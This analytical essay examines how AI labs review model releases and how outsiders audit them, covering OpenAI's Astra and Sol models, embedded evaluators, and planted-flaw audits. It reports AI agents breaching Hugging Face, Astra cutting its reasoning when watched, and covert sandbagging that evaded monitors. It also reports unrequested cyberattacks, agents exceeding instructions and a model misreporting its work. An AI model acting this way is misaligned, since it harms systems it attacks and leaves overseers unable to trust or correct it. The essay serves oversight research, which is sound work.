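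Anthropic also planned to test new cybersecurity safeguards on a less capable Opus model before offering a model like Mythos widely. This order is sensible because a safeguard failure is less harmful on a weaker model. In the meantime, the restriction depended on choosing good partners and keeping everyone else out, and testing whether the model's refusals could be bypassed would have revealed little about either. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating.

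When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family of models that summer, the US government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners and received the list of partners, as OpenAI disclosed at the time. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and people who defend networks. The broad release followed on July 9.

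Two days later, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. A longer preview would not have prevented the attack, because it came from an internal test that involved no customers. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. If so, Sol was under weaker controls inside the company than outside it, and holding a model back for internal use would have been riskier than releasing it.

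### GPT-6 Astra: the Critical designation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On August 7, it had said only that it could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1, OpenAI was confident that it did. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

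The evidence for the designation was mixed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but may have learned some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. On 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended, its best success rate was 31.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

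The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's internal experts, who asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI adopted the more cautious interpretation of these results.

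### What OpenAI required before release

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack critical systems and against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. To counter criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of the time on a set of prompts designed to trick earlier models into giving cybersecurity help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. Classifiers also screen conversations, and accounts that look risky get a version of Astra that refuses a wider range of requests.

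OpenAI added a monitor to guard against misconduct by Astra itself. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. OpenAI based it on a monitor it uses internally. Astra models must also pass an alignment test before staff can use them. The public monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so harm can happen before it reacts. In some uses of OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

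OpenAI then limited the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. The full cybersecurity features went first to a small group of testers, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. When asked to build a working demonstration of an attack, Astra does so 2.4% of the time under its default settings and 92% of the time with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's network, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. Even Daybreak Blue users get full answers to only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, many of which fall outside the programme's purpose.

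The rest of the rollout was quick. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme received Astra on September 3 with the standard safeguards in place, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is long enough to notice a common fault, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's staff needed about two days to see. Rare or carefully hidden misconduct would take longer to find.

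OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the interrupted action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. The company also says the monitor uses a significant amount of computing power.

### Who cleared Astra, and how hard the safeguards were tested

The system card states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The wording implies that the group supported the launch, but the card does not quote its recommendation. *Path to Astra* does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee with the power to halt a release, so it provides no evidence that the committee examined or cleared the model. It also does not identify who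 proposed splitting the cybersecurity features from the rest.

OpenAI tested the safeguards against misuse at least as hard as one would expect for an unrestricted launch. One part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, and the attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. They found new ways to get help building attacks, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. *Path to Astra* reports no comparable attempt to fool the people who vet Daybreak applicants, although the restriction depends on them.

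The defences against Astra's own misconduct had a weaker record. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to break into a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, although nobody had told it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every break-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI ran out of time to test this in agents doing real tasks.

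On September 28, AISI published results relevant to this second danger. In simulations, Astra carried out unrequested cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The Next Web reports that Astra carried out one kind of attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, so customers might not have seen the same behaviour.

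The finding still conflicts with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model. In OpenAI's test, which gave models hard tasks and a decoy system they could attack, Astra never attacked the decoy, while Sol did so 56% of the time. Both results can be right, since training can prevent a model from misbehaving in one situation but not in another. Within six days of the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to warn that an absence of failures did not establish reliability elsewhere.

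OpenAI kept expanding what Astra could do. On September 29, it launched "dots", agents powered by Astra that run continuously and handle email, shopping and other errands. OpenAI tested dots separately and found that they exceeded their instructions in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of samples when testers gave them five related jobs between the first task and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, but dots are meant to run for much longer than they did in these tests.

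### GPT-6.1 Sol: a substitute for the withheld model

The day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority and reporting poorly on its work, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its annual developer conference. News reports presented Sol as a replacement, and The Standard wrote that OpenAI had released it "instead". The new Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at programming and office work for a fifth of the price, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

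There is no sign that a reviewer proposed the swap. OpenAI had prices and benchmark results ready within a day, so it must have already been preparing the launch. Customers also still had GPT-6 Astra, the more obvious fallback for anyone waiting for its successor.

In the published tests, the substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol, did better than the previous Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the failure rate in a safety stress test of computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%, and that attempts to get around warnings fell from 64.4% of cases to 23.5%. GPT-6 Astra did better on both, with 2.4% and 17.4%. None of these figures is for the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Without results for that model, outsiders cannot tell whether the substitute was better than it at staying within its authority, or whether OpenAI held the two to the same standard.

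A low price can also raise the total risk, because customers can run more tasks for the same money. GPT-6.1 Sol failed the computer-use test about 1.8 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If customers ran five times as many tasks on Sol as they would have on Astra, and the ratio held in ordinary use, they would see about nine times as many failures. Stress tests exaggerate how often models fail in practice, but a cheaper model with a slightly worse record can still do more harm overall.

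OpenAI did not abandon the Astra line after withholding GPT-6.1. By November, Gray Swan was testing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When a ready option helps, and when it decides too much

Reviewers are more likely to win a restriction if the lab has already built the systems needed to put it in place quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's reviewers could ask for safeguards that the company had already designed and tested against attacks. OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February 2026, so it could restrict Astra by extending them. At a lab with no system for vetting customers, the advisers' proposal for Heron would take months to carry out, and the leaders might treat it as a refusal to launch.

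A company can also withhold a model more easily when it has something else to sell, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Sol. The safety team's evidence alone may have persuaded the leadership, but having a substitute made it easier for them to agree.

The same preparation can make release seem inevitable. Once safeguards exist, discussion tends to shift from whether to launch to which safeguards to use. In August 2026, while OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. That could well be true of the dangers the report covers, but Anthropic was judging safeguards it had designed itself, and it had a commercial reason to find them sufficient.

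Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has suggested that labs instead set a reasonable safety bar first, then take as long as they need to meet it. Delaying a release would then be routine. This approach would still depend on someone refusing to lower the bar as the launch date approached.

Better safeguards do not necessarily mean lower risk, because the model they contain may also be more dangerous. OpenAI's own figures allow a crude comparison between Astra and GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model it released later that month. Multiply how often each fails to refuse a cybersecurity jailbreak by how often it can turn a recent flaw into a full attack:

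GPT-6 Sol: 20.2% × 5.5% ≈ 1.1%

GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% × 31.5% ≈ 2.7%

Astra refuses more reliably but is about 2.4 times as dangerous by this calculation. The two rates come from different tests, and neither includes the effect of the classifiers and monitors that protect the public versions, so the result is not an estimate of real attacks. But it shows why a reviewer should not accept "our most robust model yet" as an answer to whether the model is safe enough.

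There are also doubts that no package of safeguards can address. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

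That matters because OpenAI also relied on capability tests to rate Astra below the Critical threshold in biology, and filters and vetted access cannot show whether that rating is right. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had evaded its monitors mostly when instructed to, and that it broke safety rules less often than Sol in the company's tests. Those are fair reasons to launch. But a reviewer who wanted to wait for better evidence would have had to argue against a launch with many new safeguards, even though nearly all of those safeguards addressed a different problem.

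Before the leaders see any package, the lab could ask each adviser to write down which risk worries her most and what would persuade her to withhold the model. She could then check whether the package lowers that risk. The lab should also decide in advance what would make it tighten the restrictions after launch, and name someone to watch for it. For Astra, AISI's results would have been an obvious reason to review the restrictions and reconsider the next day's launch of dots.

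## Outside checks on internal reviewers

When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, it saw unrequested cyberattacks of a kind that OpenAI's own decoy test had not produced. Outside testers can find problems that a company's staff missed because outsiders choose different tests and have less to gain from the launch.

Outside evaluators can also vouch for things the public cannot see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows it to outside evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Without such access, outsiders depend on what a company publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld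 a bad result.

A badly designed outside check could overlook the most serious risks or do more to protect AI companies than people, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outside testers run experiments on a model, much as a red team does. For GPT-5, outside groups assessed the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI lets such groups use their own methods. Outside testers need the model, enough computing power and preferably a version without safeguards, but they don't need to know who inside the company argued about the results.

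An outsider can instead review the company's written argument that a model is safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this kind of review confirmatory, because the assessor examines how the developer reached its conclusions and whether the evidence supports them. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report was largely confirmatory. The reviewer needs the full text and someone to question. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it could use five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

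An outside auditor, like an internal one, checks whether the company did what it said it would. If the red team's report on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, reached the lab's advisers two days after the launch, a tester who got past the model's filter or a reviewer who found a flaw in the case for releasing it might never learn of the delay. An auditor could find it in dated records. She would need minutes, drafts and private conversations with staff, and a company may be more reluctant to allow that than to give access to a model.

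Some assessments combine these tasks. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whole companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so METR could see more than its readers.

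### What outsiders had before November 2026

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI also tried a longer arrangement between July 21 and August 11, 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a lab with access to internal material. The assessors could read OpenAI's code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find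 flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not checked this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not disclose the redacted material on their own. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a missing passage would have exposed a trade secret or embarrassed the company.

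More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 18, 2026. They asked companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, one-on-one conversations with staff and unfiltered communication with the board. Under the letter's terms, companies could redact findings for a limited time to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property. Evaluators would have no other significant business with the company and would be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding over unwelcome findings.

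On October 14, METR published its own proposal for assessing alignment. It calls for a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, to understand the worst that the developer's AI agents could plausibly do. METR also wanted to examine incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example. Ideally, METR's staff would have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. They would interview the company's employees in private, publish promptly and disclose where the company had limited their access or redacted their work.

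### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all evaluate or study AI models. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach the same day. Depending on the task, the four groups can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

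| Assessor | What it examines | Extent of the work | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; a study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after redaction |
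| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Findings, except results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Lessons from the work, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the most fully described. It will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters most to the others because, if a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that nobody noticed its attempts.

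Apollo's assignment is roughly 24 person-months of work, far more than the six-day Hugging Face investigation, but it still involves only one team studying one kind of danger.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may approach. If someone who is not on the list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. The assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee worried about her manager is unlikely to contact them if the company has to be told first.

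Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it works poorly for opinions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she considered a safety case inadequate and that her manager ignored her. Apollo may find no document that proves her account, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it.

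Apollo has more freedom over redactions than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

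The conflicts of interest are harder to judge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team. Goodfire's work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and the blogger thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money would show that Goodfire values its independence, but its work for OpenAI still resembles product development more than an outside check, and would be hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the lab.

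### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On September 12, after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, thinks the company is quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations, given Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

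Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to the company staff's Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

METR's assignment is also "less expansive" than the broad survey METR proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Within the chosen run, however, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

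OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for testing important safety claims. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Those commitments are looser than Altman's pledge.

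Ahmad's defence is a good reason to value the assessments, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the promise. An employee can usually ask a colleague an unplanned question, and the answer may change what she investigates. Assessors who need approval for new people and topics will mostly find problems within the areas OpenAI expected them to examine. thezvi's larger objection is that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, considers the projects a reasonable first step toward broader assessments.

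### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to six people from METR. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

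METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on.

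These terms are closer than OpenAI's to Altman's pledge, but they apply only to METR, the one evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

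The ban on sharing model architecture could matter a great deal, because if Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, METR would need to know in order to judge how far to trust what the model wrote. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team is also walled off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

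Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A more basic difference from bank supervision is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it.

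### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose a more regular system, in which private auditors verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release and because a sound model test reveals little about how the company makes decisions. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

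The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident readers can be in an audit's findings, not how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in an audit at a high AAL.

| Level | What it provides | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier AI |
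| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible; pilots and research |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; pilots and research |

The levels differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, she may accept the company's word that the model she tests is the one customers use, or that it has shown her every incident. At AAL-4, she could reach a conclusion even if the company were trying to deceive her. By this standard, METR's arrangement at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, while OpenAI's agreements cover too few of the company's practices to give the same overall view.

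Model updates can make an audit's conclusions out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to be published with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and return after a new release or a serious incident.

Auditors also have an incentive to please the companies that hire them. The paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditing firms. It also proposes a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, though several of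 the proposals would also restrict auditors.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests of a model. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risk, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed or the company searched early and found no suitable evaluators. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why they used none. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, the law behind the code, binds companies whether or not they sign and lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself.

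California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments before deployment or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require an outside audit. A company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

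That last duty could matter more than the published summary, because if something goes wrong, an investigator can compare what the company knew with what it told the public.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits are too infrequent for deciding whether a particular model should launch, but auditors could use them to find patterns, such as reviews that repeatedly finish after the launch date. To do so, they would need to see the dates on internal documents as well as the finished policies.

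The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company might hire an evaluator to test a model but never let anyone examine how it decided to release it.

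Avani Desai, who runs the assessment company Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai (2026) discloses in *Schellman CEO* that her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it. Her question is still fair, since each lab can pick its own assessor.

### Can outsiders see disagreements?

A company may state in its final report that the risk is low and omit that two of its five reviewers disagreed. An outsider could use their reasons to decide what to examine, even if those reviewers were wrong. Outside checks differ greatly in how likely they are to reveal such a disagreement.

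| Check | What it can reveal about internal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of a model | Usually nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Criticism in draft internal reviews |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | What approved staff say, though Apollo needs attestation or independent proof to publish it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Potentially a good deal, through internal tools and conversations with staff |
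| EU code of practice | Mainly the company's conclusions, though the Commission can demand documents under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Conclusions in published summaries; dissent may surface through protected reports by employees |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on whether auditors see drafts and interview staff |
| White House accord | Depends on the assessor and the terms each company chooses |

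Anthropic provided the clearest public example of an outsider seeing internal criticism. For the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR could compare the company's argument with the objections of people who had the same evidence, instead of relying on a statement that the team agreed with the conclusion.

A reviewer who expects METR to read her drafts may soften her first impressions. Assessors could limit this by reading the drafts but publishing only the substance of a disagreement, without names. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from employees'. Those reports would also help readers spot an internal team that is consistently more optimistic than outsiders.

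None of OpenAI's four agreements is designed to compare the Safety Advisory Group's advice with the leadership's decisions. Transluce's planned 2027 follow-on may come closest, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how it uses alignment test results in release decisions. If that information includes the group's recommendations as well as the final decisions, Transluce could see whether the leadership overrode the group.

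## How to measure whether a review works

When a lab releases a model and nothing goes wrong, its reviewers may have done their job well, the model may have been safe from the start, or the lab may have been lucky.

Suppose a lab with careful reviewers has a serious failure after 2% of its releases, and a lab with careless reviewers after 10%. The chance that each gets through ten releases without one is

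careful lab: 0.98^10 ≈ 82%

careless lab: 0.90^10 ≈ 35%

More than a third of careless labs would therefore get through ten releases without a disaster. A lab that wants to know sooner whether its review works has to measure something more common than disasters.

### Planted flaws

A lab can plant flaws in the material its reviewers examine and count how many they find. Software companies did this with deliberate bugs in the 1970s, borrowing the idea from a radar system that used it to keep operators alert.

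Suppose staff outside the red team plant 20 flaws in a copy of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, and the red team finds 14, a catch rate of 70%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%, so the red team might be missing about half of all such flaws or only one in seven. If it found 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

The lab can use the catch rate to estimate how many real flaws remain. If the red team found 35 real flaws, and it catches real flaws as often as planted ones, Heron had about 35 / 0.70 = 50 real flaws, and about 15 remain. At the ends of the interval, about 6 or 38 would remain.

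The estimate depends on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the real ones. They are probably easier, because people can only plant the kinds of flaw they have already thought of.

A lab can also plant flaws outside the model, which costs less than training a special copy. It could switch off one of Heron's filters before a test, or add a claim to the safety case that the attached logs contradict. It could also file a realistic fake alert about agents passing notes to one another and see whether it reaches the head of incident response. That would test how warnings travel through the company, which is where OpenAI's review failed before the Hugging Face breach. Someone has to keep a sealed list of the planted items and remove them all before the leaders make a real decision.

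A manager who wants a high catch rate can plant obvious flaws or tell reviewers that a test is under way. Reviewers can raise their own score by flagging everything. To prevent this, the lab can have an outsider choose the flaws, run the test unannounced, and mix in clean material so that false alarms count against the reviewers.

### Blind audits of models with a planted objective

AI researchers have used planted flaws to test how well people can find hidden goals in models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed its training process would reward, even when users did not want this, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, while the fourth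 could only send it prompts.

Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed was limited to prompts. This suggests that reviewers need more than the ability to prompt a model, but only one team was limited this way, so the result could also reflect that team's skill or luck.

An experiment like this is hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot search for it again. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as auditors. In 2025, an agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours. That is also a 70% catch rate, but with only ten behaviours the confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

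Sheshadri and colleagues later built a much larger test. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

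The catch rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had tougher training against confessing. A lab could therefore more than double its reviewers' apparent skill by changing how it plants flaws. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a reviewer who gave her lab's leaders one correct theory and nine wrong ones would not help them much.

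*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a lab's real review. The researchers trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent then ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts per model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

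Bowman identified all five correctly. Working alone, the agent found only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them into an overall report and average scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Advisers who receive only a summary of a red team's work could miss a flaw in the same way.

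Anthropic concluded that its audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteur models to hide, and say subtler ones would be harder to catch.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results from a tougher experiment. One team trained five models, two to underperform deliberately on tests and three to have distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three models with distracting habits. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

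Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. Still, their experiment shows why planted-flaw tests need some models that look suspicious but have no planted flaw. They also found that training an underperforming model on a single correct answer restored its full ability. As a partial remedy, a lab could do this before measuring dangerous abilities, even if it could not tell whether the model had been holding back.

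### Two teams searching separately

A lab can estimate how many flaws its reviewers missed by having two teams search the same model independently and comparing their lists, without planting any flaws. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in Heron, another finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all Heron's flaws, its own 24 must be 40% of the total:

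30 × 24 / 12 = 60 flaws in all

Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so an estimated 18 remain. The result is sensitive to the overlap. If the lists had shared nine flaws instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 80, with 35 still to be found.

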